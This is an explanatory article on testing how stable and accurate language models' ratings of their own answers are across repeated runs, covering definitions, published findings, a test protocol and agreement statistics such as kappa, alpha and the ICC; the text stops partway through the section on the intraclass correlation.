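# Measuring whether a language model's self-evaluation is stable across repeated runs, and what this means for using it as an auditor

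## Self-evaluation, repeated runs and what can be unstable

Self-evaluation is a language model's assessment of its own answers. After the model answers, the user asks it to mark the answer out of ten or state the probability that it is correct. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* that this number arrives as text, like the answer itself, so users can get it even from commercial models that hide their internal probabilities. They can then spend their limited checking time on the answers with low numbers. This works only if the numbers reflect the quality of the answers and the model gives much the same number when asked again. Few researchers have tested the second condition on models rating their own work. Most of the evidence concerns judges, which are models that rate or compare answers, usually those written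 by other models.

Ratings can fail the second condition badly. In *Self-Audit Calibration Governs Architectural Effectiveness in Semi-Determinate Domains*, Pandit, Pandit and Pandit gave the same ten science problems to Perplexity, an AI search assistant, in three separate sessions early in 2026. They marked its work 7 out of 10 every time. Perplexity rated its own work 8 in the first session and 1 in the second and third.

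Those last three numbers are self-ratings: a self-rating is the number or verdict a model gives one of its own answers, or here a set of ten. The actual score, 7, is the mark the work earns when someone checks it against the correct answers or a rubric, independently of the model. A run is one complete pass through the test in a fresh session, with nothing from earlier passes left in the conversation. (Some papers, this one included, write "self-audit" for self-evaluation.)

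### Accuracy, offset, discrimination and stability

A claim that some model "evaluates itself reliably" could refer to several properties, and a model can have one of them without the others.

Accuracy is how well the model does the task, measured by its average actual score. Offset is the average self-rating minus the average actual score. Perplexity's offset was +1 in the first run and −6 in the other two. Discrimination is how well the self-ratings separate better answers from worse ones. A model discriminates well if the answers it rates 8 are better than the ones it rates 4, even if their actual scores are 5 and 1. Stability is how closely a model's self-ratings agree across runs.

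| Property | A model that has this property and lacks the rest |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Averages 9 out of 10 on the task, but gives its answers arbitrary low ratings, different ones in each run |
| Offset near zero | Averages 3 and rates itself 3 on average, but scatters the ratings over its answers by chance, afresh in each run |
| Discrimination | Averages 3 and always rates its better answers above its worse ones, but sits 2 points too high in one run and 5 too high in the next |
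| Stability | Averages 3 and gives every answer a 10 in every run |

Psychologists who study metacognition, people's knowledge of their own thinking, had already drawn part of this distinction. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call offset "bias" and discrimination "sensitivity", and warn that researchers often conflate the two. In their example, a person marks every judgement "low confidence" out of shyness, so researchers can learn almost nothing from the ratings about whether that person can tell a right judgement from a wrong one. Grok, another model that Pandit and colleagues tested, came close to this. It earned 7.5 or 8 out of 10 in each run but rated its work at 0 or 1. The offset was steady, and so large that the ratings had little room to separate good answers from bad.

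Inconsistent vocabulary makes matters worse. Fleming and Lau list "reliability" among the current names for discrimination, while most of the measurement literature uses the word for stability. They list "calibration" as a name for offset, but Pandit and colleagues use it for a rank correlation, a measure of discrimination that shows, on a scale from −1 to 1, how far two sets of scores put items in the same order. Research on human examiners has the same problem. *Quantifying marker agreement* lists reliability, accuracy, agreement, consistency, concordance and several other terms, and notes that writers use the same term in different ways. It is safer to ignore the label and check whether the researchers compared ratings with actual scores or with earlier ratings.

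The four properties are distinct, but accuracy and discrimination are not fully independent. Someone who guesses every answer on a two-choice test cannot tell the right answers from the wrong ones, because the right ones are right by chance. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, checked this in three large human datasets and found that all five traditional measures of discrimination rose steeply as the task got easier. One model may therefore score higher on discrimination than another only because its test was easier.

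People readily mistake stability for quality. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI, gives the standard example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable and still wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open-weight judges each score 300 short responses three times on a scale of 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Yet their rank correlations with the average of nine human raters were only 0.26 and 0.30, and their scores were about 23 and 10 points too high. The human raters agreed closely with one another, so noise in their ratings cannot explain the mismatch.

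*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) compares four model judges of simulated counselling sessions and reports larger differences between judges. It measures stability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between repeated runs. The ICC for a single run ranged from 0.33 to 0.96, depending on the judge and the scale. High ICCs were associated with scores systematically higher than an expert panel's on two of the scales.

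### What counts as a repetition

Pandit and colleagues suggest that Perplexity's self-evaluation is inconsistent "across repeated exposures to the same problem type". The phrase could describe at least three different experiments, and a changed rating means something different in each.

In rescoring, the model rates the same answer again, so any change in the rating comes from the act of rating. Some change is expected because language models usually choose each next word partly at random. The wording of the request also matters. Meyer and colleagues come closest to testing rescoring on a model's own work. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for the probability that their own trivia answers were right, then asked about the same answers again with a paraphrased question and with a reversed one about the probability of being wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ratings moved by 0.043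 to 0.084 on average. Ratings for between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8, depending on the model and the wording. Because the prompts differed, these figures do not show how much the ratings would have moved if the researchers had repeated the same request word for word.

When judges rescore other models' work under an unchanged prompt, their consistency varies widely. Tiwari found figures of 92% and 97%, but *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases on MTBench, a set of open-ended chat questions. The same model was far more consistent on another benchmark. A stability figure measured for one model on one kind of task should therefore not be assumed to hold for other models or tasks.

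In re-answering, the model answers the same problem again and rates the new answer, so a changed rating may be correct. *EMPATH* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support chatbots, shows how much answers can vary. It ran identical inputs through each chatbot five times and had a judge score the new replies. For Claude Opus 4.7, the score for pointing a user in crisis towards help ranged from 2 to 10. Some of that spread may come from the judge, but a reply with a full referral and a reply with almost none deserve different scores. If the chatbot had rated itself 10 one day and 2 the next, both ratings could have been correct. Conversely, if a model rates itself 8 both times when the first answer deserved 9 and the second 3, its rating is stable because it missed the difference.

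When a model answers the problems again in each run, each rating therefore needs to be compared with the actual score of the answer it rates. Perplexity answered the same ten problems afresh in every run. Its total score stayed at 7, so a drop in overall quality doesn't explain why its self-rating fell from 8 to 1. But its answers did change, because it scored nothing on the tenth problem in the first two runs and something in the third. It must have lost marks on other problems for the total to stay the same.

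The third experiment uses new problems of the same type, such as ten probability questions this week and ten different ones next week. This is the plainest reading of the phrase that Pandit and colleagues use, though it is not what they did. It is also closest to ordinary use, where a model seldom sees the same problem twice. Individual ratings can't be compared across the two sets because the problems differ, and an average self-rating that drops from 8 to 5 may mean only that the second set was harder. The offset and discrimination can be compared, because they relate the ratings in each set to the actual scores. Even these will vary somewhat, because any set of problems is a sample. Stanford AIMS Lab describes a 200-item coding benchmark as one draw from all the coding problems there could be, and says another draw would rank models somewhat differently.

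### Where the idea comes from

Education researchers asked the same questions about human examiners. Meadows and Billington (2005) trace research on how reliably examiners mark back to a 1912 study by Starch and Elliott. In the 1930s Philip Hartog and E. C. Rhodes reported on what was in effect a rescoring experiment, and The Spectator's *The Examiners Examined* (1936) relays their figures. Fourteen examiners marked fifteen school history scripts and sorted them into Failure, Pass and Credit. A year later they received the same scripts again, with no trace of the first marking. In 92 of the 210 cases the examiner reached a different verdict, and one examiner changed the verdict on eight of the fifteen scripts. All fifteen scripts had originally received the same middling mark, so a small shift could sometimes carry one over a boundary. But one examiner's two marks for the same script differed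 by 30, on a scale that ended at 96.

Researchers on marking distinguish this from disagreement between examiners. Curcin (2010), in *A review of literature on item-level marker agreement*, uses "inter-marker agreement" for different people marking the same material and "intra-marker consistency" for how steady one person is. The latter is more generally called intra-rater reliability, and it corresponds to rescoring. Re-answering corresponds to test-retest reliability, where the same person sits the same test on two occasions. A set of new problems of the same type is roughly a parallel form, meaning a second test built to be equivalent to the first. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, applies these terms to language models and uses "parallel forms" for prompts that differ in wording but mean the same. By that usage, Meyer and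 colleagues ran a parallel-forms test of rescoring.

The analogy is limited because Hartog and Rhodes's examiners had a year to forget the scripts, whereas a model with no stored memory of earlier chats can repeat the exercise in a fresh session within minutes. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) notes that memory, mood and context add noise when people retake a questionnaire. The models' descriptions of their own behaviour barely changed between independent conversations, with correlations of at least 0.965, but these descriptions did not match how the models behaved.

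Retests of people show that average confidence can be stable from day to day even when the measured link between confidence and correctness is not. Rahnev compared the confidence ratings of 70 people over six days. Their average confidence had an ICC above 0.86. Even with 400 judgements behind each estimate, none of the 17 measures of how well confidence tracked correctness had an ICC above about 0.75, and most were below 0.5.

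### A small example

Suppose a model has written six answers, A to F, and a human marker has given each an actual score out of ten. The answers stay fixed, and the model rates all six in each of three runs, so this is rescoring.

| Answer | Actual score | Self-rating, run 1 | Self-rating, run 2 | Self-rating, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
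| D | 5 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| E | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| F | 2 | 4 | 0 | 7 |

Run 1 puts the answers in the right order. Its ratings are correct for the two best answers and slightly too high for the rest, especially the two worst. Run 2 keeps that order, but every rating is four points lower than in run 1, so even the best answer gets a mediocre rating. Run 3 has the same six ratings as run 1, from 4 to 9, but assigns them to different answers, so F, the worst answer, is rated above A, the best. Someone who checked only the average rating would see a problem in run 2 but no difference between runs 1 and 3, while someone who checked only the order would see a problem only in run 3.

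An auditor is a model whose rating decides whether a system accepts an answer, rejects it or sends it for review. The same answer therefore needs to get nearly the same rating each time. With a pass mark of 6, the model in the table would accept A, B, C and D in run 1, nothing in run 2, and A, B, D and F in run 3.

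## How to set up the test

A test of self-evaluation needs problems, repeated runs, a fixed way of asking for the ratings, actual scores and a baseline. A mistake in any of these can make a useless auditor look good or a useful one look bad, and the later calculations seldom expose it.

### Choosing the problems

The problems should all be of one type, such as school probability questions with a numerical answer, and the tester should define the type before collecting them. A mixed set can make a model seem better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones than it is within any one type. A common measure of this ability is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 arithmetic problems right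 but only 40 of 100 translations, and rates all its arithmetic 9 and all its translations 5. Its AUROC over the whole set is 0.77. Within either type it is 0.5, because the model gives every answer of that type the same rating.

Discrimination, like stability, varies by type of task. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 38 tasks and found that self-ratings predicted failure better on recall than on multi-step reasoning.

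The set also needs questions of varied difficulty. Suppose a model answers 98 of 100 problems correctly and rates each of those answers 9. Its AUROC then depends entirely on how it rates the two wrong answers. The AUROC is 1 if it rates both of them 5, but 0.5 if it rates one 5 and the other 10. AUROC is undefined for a model with no errors. The trivia test that Meyer and colleagues ran came close to this problem. DeepSeek Flash made nine errors on 99 questions and Claude Sonnet 5 made eight, too few for firm comparisons. Very hard sets have the same problem because they produce too few right answers.

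A test set is most informative when the model gets about half of it right. A hundred answers then yield 2,500 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, compared with 196 pairs at 98% accuracy. Accuracy between 30% and 70% is workable. Strong models now get nearly everything right on many older benchmarks, so the tester may need harder material. Six of the main models that Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested scored between 27% and 52% on the harder half of their tasks, which includes questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

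When the problems vary in difficulty, a model can reach a decent AUROC just by basing its self-evaluations on how hard each problem looks, without examining its answers. That may be good enough for deciding which problems to send to a person. But an auditor also has to tell a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same problem, and testing this requires having the model answer each problem more than once.

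### Repeating the answers and the ratings

Rescoring alone covers only the answers the model happened to give first, and re-answering alone mixes changes in the answers with changes in the ratings. A crossed design separates the two. The model answers each problem several times, the tester stores the answers, and every rating run then covers every stored answer. For a single problem the results might look like this:

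| Stored answer | Actual score | Rating run 1 | Rating run 2 | Rating run 3 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| Second | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Third | 8 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The ratings in each row stay within a point of their average, but the averages differ by more than that. The model consistently rates the third answer lower than the other two. This is a mistake, because the third answer is almost as good as the first. The model also misses the weakness of the second answer. With only the first rating run, the tester would have seen 8, 8 and 5 and could not have known whether the model would keep rating the third answer low or had done so by chance.

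Testers can add further conditions in the same way. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges classify 141 safety-test items eight times under every combination of five prompt wordings and three temperature settings, for a total of 50,760 requests. Because each judge classified every item under every condition, Messing could estimate how much each source contributed to the variation. The largest share, 44%, came from judges disagreeing about particular items.

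In Messing's results, a design with three judges, three prompts and no repeats cut the uncertainty of the average result by 49% compared with one judge and one prompt. The full design, with all eight repeats, cost far more and cut it by only another 3%. Adding more items usually helped most. Repeats matter more when the goal is to measure stability rather than a precise average, because the test has to show how well repeated runs agree. Testers can still keep the number of repeats modest and spend the rest of the budget on more items.

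The repeats must also be real ones. Four precautions matter most:

- **Fresh sessions.** Each answer and each rating should have its own new conversation. If a model rates 100 answers in one long conversation, its earlier ratings stay in view and may influence the later ones. A run then consists of many short conversations.
- **No stored replies.** Some evaluation software saves each reply and returns the saved copy when it meets an identical request. Three runs then produce three copies of one reply, and the model looks perfectly stable. The tester should switch this off. (Prompt caching, which only saves the work of reading a repeated prompt, is harmless because the model still writes a new reply.)
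- **Random order.** The tester should shuffle the requests afresh in every run. Otherwise a change in the service halfway through could affect all the hard problems and none of the easy ones.
- **Full records.** Lin recommends recording the provider, model, version, query date and sampling settings, and archiving the exact prompts and raw outputs. Providers sometimes update a model without announcing it, and a change of model between runs would look like unstable self-evaluation.

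The records should show the settings that the provider actually applied. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) requested a temperature of 0, the least random setting, for every model in their benchmark, but Anthropic and OpenAI imposed a temperature of 1 on their models when they reasoned before replying. Replies can differ even when the temperature is actually 0, so repeated runs are still needed.

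### Asking for the rating

The model can rate itself before or after answering. A rating given beforehand is a forecast, which can help decide which problems to attempt. Bhattacharyya and colleagues let models reflect on a hard problem and then choose whether to answer it. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was right on 28% of the problems when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, it was right on 35% of the problems it chose to answer after reflecting on its confidence, and 39% after reflecting on the effort required. Gemini 3.0 Flash gained less than one percentage point from either kind of reflection. Forecasts can be badly wrong. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 put its chance of answering a question correctly at 0.6, with the correct answer in front of it, and then chose the wrong option in all five attempts.

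An auditor's rating has to come after the answer, because a forecast cannot distinguish between several answers to the same problem. The model can give the rating in the same reply as the answer or in a separate request that shows it the stored answer. Neither method is consistently better. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek's AUROC was 0.956 when it gave its confidence along with the answer and 0.920 when it did so in a second request. Sonnet's AUROC was higher with the second request, at 0.959 compared with 0.937. The second request also made DeepSeek much too cautious, with an average confidence of 0.78 although 91% of its answers were right.

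An answer can be rescored only if the score is asked for in a separate request. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) includes a prompt that can be used as a template. It shows the model the question, the answer options and its previous answer, and asks for one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning. The tester can decide whether to allow reasoning and whether to show the model its full working or just its final answer, but these choices must stay the same in every run.

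#### One question or several

Most researchers ask a model only how confident it is. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested whether other questions work better, using ones from psychological research on how people appraise situations. They tested twelve models, from small open-weight ones to GPT 5.2 mini and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 38 tasks in eight domains, including coding, mathematics, science and understanding people. Each domain had about 400 problems at each of two difficulty levels. After solving a problem, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10 in the same reply: its effort, its understanding of the problem, its ability to solve it, how pleasant the task was, the effect on its self-esteem, the effect on its goals, and its confidence. The first six came in random order, and confidence always came last so that it could not influence the others.

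Effort and ability were usually the best predictors of failure, and high effort predicted a wrong answer. The table gives the average gain in AUROC from using each model's best question instead of confidence.

| Models | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 10.1 points | 6.7 points |
| Open-source | 8.4 points | 8.9 points |

(A point is 0.01 of AUROC.) These figures somewhat overstate what a new user would gain, because the researchers chose each model's best question using the same results they used to measure the gain. Confidence is one of the seven questions, so the best of the seven can never do worse than confidence, and luck alone would produce some improvement. But luck would not explain why the questions about effort and ability were so often the best, while those about pleasantness, self-esteem and goals added little.

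The best question also depended on the task. Asking about effort worked best on reasoning problems, while asking about ability or confidence worked best on recall problems. Averaging all seven ratings worked worse than using confidence alone, but statistical models trained on marked answers combined the ratings well. A tester using several questions therefore needs one set of problems for choosing or weighting the questions and another for measuring how well they work.

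Asking seven questions together did not seem to distort the replies. The researchers asked four of the models each question separately, on a small subset of the standard tasks, and compared the ratings with those from the full questionnaire. The ICCs for confidence, effort, ability and understanding were between 0.88 and 0.97. Each request also required the model to answer the task again, so this is one of the few direct measurements of how stable self-ratings are when a model produces a new answer, although the models may often have repeated the same one.

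The effort question is about work the model has just done, so it makes little sense in a fresh session where the model only sees a stored answer. The tester can collect effort ratings with the answers but can't rescore them in the way described above.

#### The scale

Models use little of a scale from 0 to 100, so it is less precise than it looks. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) tested six models on three sets of questions and found that each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of all its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated 68% of its answers 100, but only 79% of those were right.

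They then varied the scale. Their main measure is 1 when the ratings separate right from wrong answers as well as the model's task performance allows, and lower when they do worse. On this measure, a scale of 0 to 20 beat 0 to 100 by between 0.03 and 0.08 for all six models and for a seventh added as a check. A scale of 0 to 5 was worse than either for every model, and 0 to 10 did about as well as 0 to 100. Unusual ranges caused errors. On a scale of 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's ratings fell clearly outside the range. The advantage of 0 to 20 is consistent but modest, and the evidence for it comes from questions with definite answers.

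A model's tendency to favour certain numbers also inflates its measured stability, because a model that rates nearly every answer 95 will give almost the same ratings on every run. The tester should therefore plot the ratings before calculating anything from them.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a model's confidence varies with the format used to measure it and is not a single stable quantity. The formats compared include a 0–100 rating and a choice between answering and passing, in which a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses two. If the auditor will have to accept or reject answers, the tester should therefore have it make that same decision in the test, or set the cut-off from ratings collected in exactly the format the auditor will use.

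#### Missing and unreadable ratings

Some replies will contain no rating, two ratings, or a number outside the scale. Dropping these replies makes the model look more stable than it is, because it excludes cases the model failed to handle. Asking again until the model gives a valid rating hides a form of instability. Filling the gaps with the model's average rating is worse, because it adds ratings that agree perfectly.

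Researchers have found better ways to handle unreadable replies. Zeng and colleagues give them the worst possible score, so that a model can't improve its result by refusing. This works for ranking models, but it mixes poor formatting with poor judgement. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) separates the two by analysing confidence only for prompts where at least 80% of the replies are readable, and it reports the readable share as a separate finding. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) repeats each question 20 times for most models and counts invalid replies as a separate category. Counting invalid replies separately is the most natural method for an auditor. An answer without a usable rating goes to a person for review, and the tester reports how often this happens and whether it happens with the same answers in every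 run.

### Marking the answers

The actual scores need as much care as the ratings. Problems with checkable answers are the easiest to mark, but automatic marking makes mistakes. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, the marking program rejected "Hazell" because the answer key said "James Hazell". After the researchers checked every answer marked wrong and removed one disputed question, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.909 and Sonnet's from 0.88 to 0.919. When the program marks a right answer wrong, a model that was sure of it looks overconfident. The researchers did not check the answers marked right, so any wrong answers the program had accepted would have stayed in the data.

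Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that random marking errors pull AUROC towards 0.5. Suppose that half the answers are right, the true AUROC is 0.90, and the marker gets one answer in ten wrong at random. The measured AUROC will be about 0.82, and the model will seem worse at evaluating its own answers than it is.

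Errors that the marker shares with the ratings are more dangerous, because they can push the result up as well as down. Santilli and colleagues study errors related to answer length. Marking by word overlap with a reference answer tends to favour short answers, and many measures of a model's uncertainty also depend on length. Under this kind of marking, answer length alone looked like a competitive predictor of correctness, but it ranked last when language models did the marking.

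They recommend using a language model as the marker, after checking it against human markers. The marker should not be the model under test. A model that makes a mistake in its answer may make the same mistake when marking it, which would make its high self-rating appear justified. A closely related model carries some of the same risk. Human checks of an automatic marker also have to cover enough cases to find errors. When Meyer and colleagues had Sonnet compare 100 biographical claims with Wikipedia, it labelled 20 of them as contradicted, and the researchers overturned 15 of those labels.

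Essays, advice and other open-ended work need a rubric and at least two people to mark them without seeing the self-ratings or each other's marks. Averaging their marks removes some of the noise. In one dataset that Messing used, nine people judged which country a text favoured. Individually they agreed moderately, with a coefficient of 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but the average of all nine had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.85. The average of two markers will be less reliable, but comparing their marks will show how much they disagree, and so how closely the tester can expect any self-rating to follow their marks.

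### Comparing the model with a dummy predictor

Self-ratings can come close to the actual scores without containing any information about individual answers. Zeng and colleagues account for this in a benchmark where models predict aspects of their own behaviour, such as whether changing a prompt would change their answer. They compare each model with a dummy predictor, a rule that uses the model's overall record but not the particular problem. When the task is to predict how likely the model is to be right, the dummy always gives the model's average accuracy.

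On a scale from 0 to 1, each prediction scores 1 minus the squared difference between the prediction and the true value. The model's skill is its average score minus the dummy's. If a model gets 90% of its answers right, the dummy predicts 0.9 every time and scores 0.91. Self-ratings that score 0.88 look excellent, but their skill is −0.03, so the user would have done better to ignore them and assume 0.9 throughout. If a model gets half its answers right, the dummy scores only 0.75, so self-ratings that score 0.85 have a skill of +0.10, even though they score lower than the first model's.

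The best of the 18 models in the benchmark, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an overall skill of only +0.147 out of a maximum of 1. That score averages nine kinds of question. Only one concerns correctness, and it asks for a forecast rather than a rating of a finished answer. The score is evidence that the baseline is hard to beat, but it does not measure how well these models would audit their own work.

The dummy is a useful baseline because it is perfectly stable and has no offset, yet its AUROC is exactly 0.5. If a model can't beat it, the model's ratings as given are no more useful than its past accuracy. But the comparison also penalises offset. A model that ranks its answers perfectly but rates them all far too low may score worse than the dummy, even though a simple correction would make its ratings valuable. The tester should therefore report both skill and discrimination.

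### A protocol

The following plan uses 100 problems, with three answers to each problem and five ratings of each answer. These numbers are a reasonable compromise between the considerations above, and a pilot may justify changing them.

1. Collect 130 problems of one type, with correct answers or a rubric. Use 30 of them as a pilot, with one answer and one rating each. Adjust the difficulty of the remaining problems if the model gets fewer than 30% or more than 70% right, and revise the prompt if more than a few ratings are unreadable. Leave the pilot problems out of the main test.
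2. Have the model answer each of the 100 remaining problems three times, in separate new conversations with stored replies switched off. Save all 300 answers. To include ratings of effort and ability, ask for them here, after the answer.
3. Mark the 300 answers before anyone looks at the ratings. If a program does the marking, have a person check every answer it marks wrong and at least 50 that it marks right. If the marking needs a rubric, have two people mark every answer independently.
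4. Carry out five rating runs on at least two different days. In each run, show the model all 300 answers in a new random order, one per conversation, and ask how likely the answer is to be correct, from 0 (certainly wrong) to 20 (certainly right). For work marked by rubric, ask what mark it deserves. This gives 1,500 ratings.
5. Record unreadable ratings as a category of their own. Plot the rest, and convert ratings and actual scores to the same scale.
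6. Calculate the dummy predictor's score from the model's average actual score.

The plan takes 1,800 requests, not counting the pilot. Human marking will often cost more than the requests. Messing paid about $12 for all 50,760 calls in the safety test, although long answers from the strongest models cost far more per request. Someone with less time could use 60 problems, with two answers to each problem and three ratings of each answer, for a total of 120 answers to mark and 360 ratings to collect.

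The three answers to a problem tend to be similar, as do the five ratings of each answer, so the 1,500 ratings are not independent. Lin warns that treating such data as independent makes results look more certain than they are. The calculations should therefore account for the grouping by problem. If the model will audit new work, the tester should also run the same plan on a second set of 100 problems of the same type, with every prompt and cut-off fixed in advance.

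## Calculating how stable the self-ratings are

Stability depends only on the ratings, so the tester can calculate it without knowing which answers are right. The formulas below are for rescoring, in which the answers stay fixed. For re-answering, the tester should instead measure how much the gap between the rating and the actual score changes from run to run.

The worked example for each formula uses the six answers from earlier, A to F. The model rated them 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 in run 1, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in run 2, and 6, 9, 4, 8, 5 and 7 in run 3.

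### Agreement and flip rate

Exact agreement is the share of pairs of ratings of the same answer that are identical. Three runs give three pairs for each answer, so the example has 18 pairs. Only one pair matches (E got a 5 in runs 1 and 3), so exact agreement is 1/18, or 6%. The measure suits verdicts and very short scales, but it is too strict for a scale from 0 to 20 because a change from 14 to 15 counts as much as a change from 2 to 19.

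The mean absolute difference is the average distance between two ratings of the same answer. It is 4 points between runs 1 and 2, and 2 points between runs 1 and 3. Meyer and colleagues used this measure when they reworded their confidence question. Because an average can be small even when a few ratings change a lot, they also counted the answers whose rating changed by at least 0.2, and found that these were 4% to 9% of the total.

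Some researchers report the share of items that get the same verdict in every run. This share falls as runs are added, because a single differing verdict disqualifies an item. If a model departs from its usual accept-or-reject verdict 10% of the time at random, its verdicts on an item will all match 73% of the time with three runs but only 35% of the time with ten. Figures based on different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

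The flip rate, the share of repeated verdicts on an item that differ from its most common verdict, largely avoids this problem. With a pass mark of 6, the model accepts A in runs 1 and 3 and rejects it in run 2, so one of A's three verdicts is a flip. B, C, D and F also have one flip each, and E has none, so the flip rate is 5/18, or 28%. This is close to the maximum of 33% for three runs, since at most one of three accept-or-reject verdicts can be in the minority. With more runs, the maximum rises towards 50%.

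The flip rate also depends on the pass mark. If the pass mark were 10, the model would reject every answer in every run and the flip rate would be zero. The tester should calculate the flip rate at the pass mark the auditor will use.

### Correcting for chance

Two runs can agree often even if the ratings don't depend on what is being rated. *Rating Roulette* gives the example of two raters who each apply the same label to 95% of items at random. They will agree on 90.5% of items on average, so 90% agreement is slightly worse than chance.

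Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pairs of verdicts that match. Expected agreement is the sum of the squared shares of each verdict. In the example, 8 of the 18 pairs match, or 0.444. The model accepted 8 times and rejected 10 times, so expected agreement is (8/18)² + (10/18)², or 0.506. Kappa is therefore −0.13. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement, so at this pass mark the model's verdicts match slightly less often than expected by chance.

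Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

To calculate alpha, the tester chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings. For verdicts, the distance is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, which makes alpha very close to Fleiss' kappa. For numerical ratings, the distance is usually the squared difference, so a move from 8 to 7 counts as 1 and a move from 8 to 2 counts as 36. A third distance measure suits ordered categories with unequal gaps, such as "poor", "fair" and "good". Alpha also works when some ratings are missing.

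In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier used alpha to test three open-weight judges: Llama 3.1 70B, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3 32B. Each judge rated the same material three times with the same prompt and settings. On SummaC, a benchmark of news summaries, the judges decided whether each summary was factually consistent with its article. On MT-Bench, they compared two chatbots' replies and chose a winner or a tie.

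| Judge | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

By convention, an alpha of 0.8 or more counts as good agreement, and no judge reached it on either benchmark. Three runs were enough to show the problem, since using up to ten in early trials made no significant difference. The results show that the same request can produce quite different verdicts. They don't predict how stable a current model's ratings of its own answers would be, because these judges rated other models' work at a temperature of 0.6 and stronger models have since appeared.

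Kappa and alpha can be low when one verdict is rare, even if the runs almost always agree. Suppose a model checks the same 100 answers twice and rejects one answer in each run, but not the same one. The runs agree on 98 answers, yet kappa is −0.01. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) reports a milder case from a test in which models checked whether workplace documents followed written instructions. On one yes-or-no check, repeated verdicts agreed 99.8% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.52. Shergadwala treats the low kappa as a statistical artefact and prefers another agreement coefficient, Gwet's AC1, which was 0.996.

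AC1 has the same formula as kappa but estimates expected agreement differently. With two possible verdicts, the estimate is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of acceptances. This is close to zero when nearly all the verdicts are the same, so AC1 stays close to plain agreement. In the example with 100 answers, AC1 is 0.98.

For an auditor, though, the low kappa in that example is informative. The model rejected two answers and failed to repeat either rejection. If its job is to catch rare bad answers, this matters more than the 98 easy acceptances. The tester should therefore report one more figure: of the answers rejected in one run, the share that the model rejects again in another. Here it is zero. (If every verdict in every run is the same, kappa is zero divided by zero and has no value. Shergadwala counted such cases as 1.)

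### Comparing the order of the answers

Spearman's rank correlation shows whether two runs put the answers in the same order. The tester ranks the answers within each run, takes the difference d between each answer's two ranks, and calculates:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of answers. Runs 1 and 2 have identical ranks, so their correlation is 1. Between runs 1 and 3, the ranks of A, C and F differ by 3, D's by 2 and B's by 1, while E's stays the same. The squared differences add up to 32, so the correlation is 1 − 192/210, or about 0.09, which means the order in run 3 is almost unrelated to the order in run 1.

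Kendall's W extends this to any number of runs. It is 1 if all the runs have the same order, and the tester can calculate it from the average of the Spearman correlations between all pairs of runs:

W = (1 + (m − 1) × average correlation) / m

Here m is the number of runs. The three correlations in the example are 1, 0.09 and 0.09, which average 0.39, so W is 0.59. This looks respectable only because unrelated runs, whose average correlation is about 0, already give a W of about 1/m, or 0.33 with three runs. The average correlation is therefore easier to interpret.

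Rank measures ignore the level of the ratings, so they don't detect the four-point drop in run 2. They also work poorly when many answers share the same rating. The short formula above assumes no ties. Statistical software gives tied answers the average of their ranks, but when most answers are rated 95, the correlation then depends on the few that are not. For this reason, Bhattacharyya and colleagues used the ICC instead of rank correlation when they compared self-ratings from two versions of their questionnaire.

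### The intraclass correlation

The ICC is calculated from the ratings themselves rather than their ranks. The tester first splits the variation in the ratings into three variances: one for differences between answers, one for differences between whole runs, and a remainder for changes that affect a particular answer in a particular run. The ICC then has two main forms:

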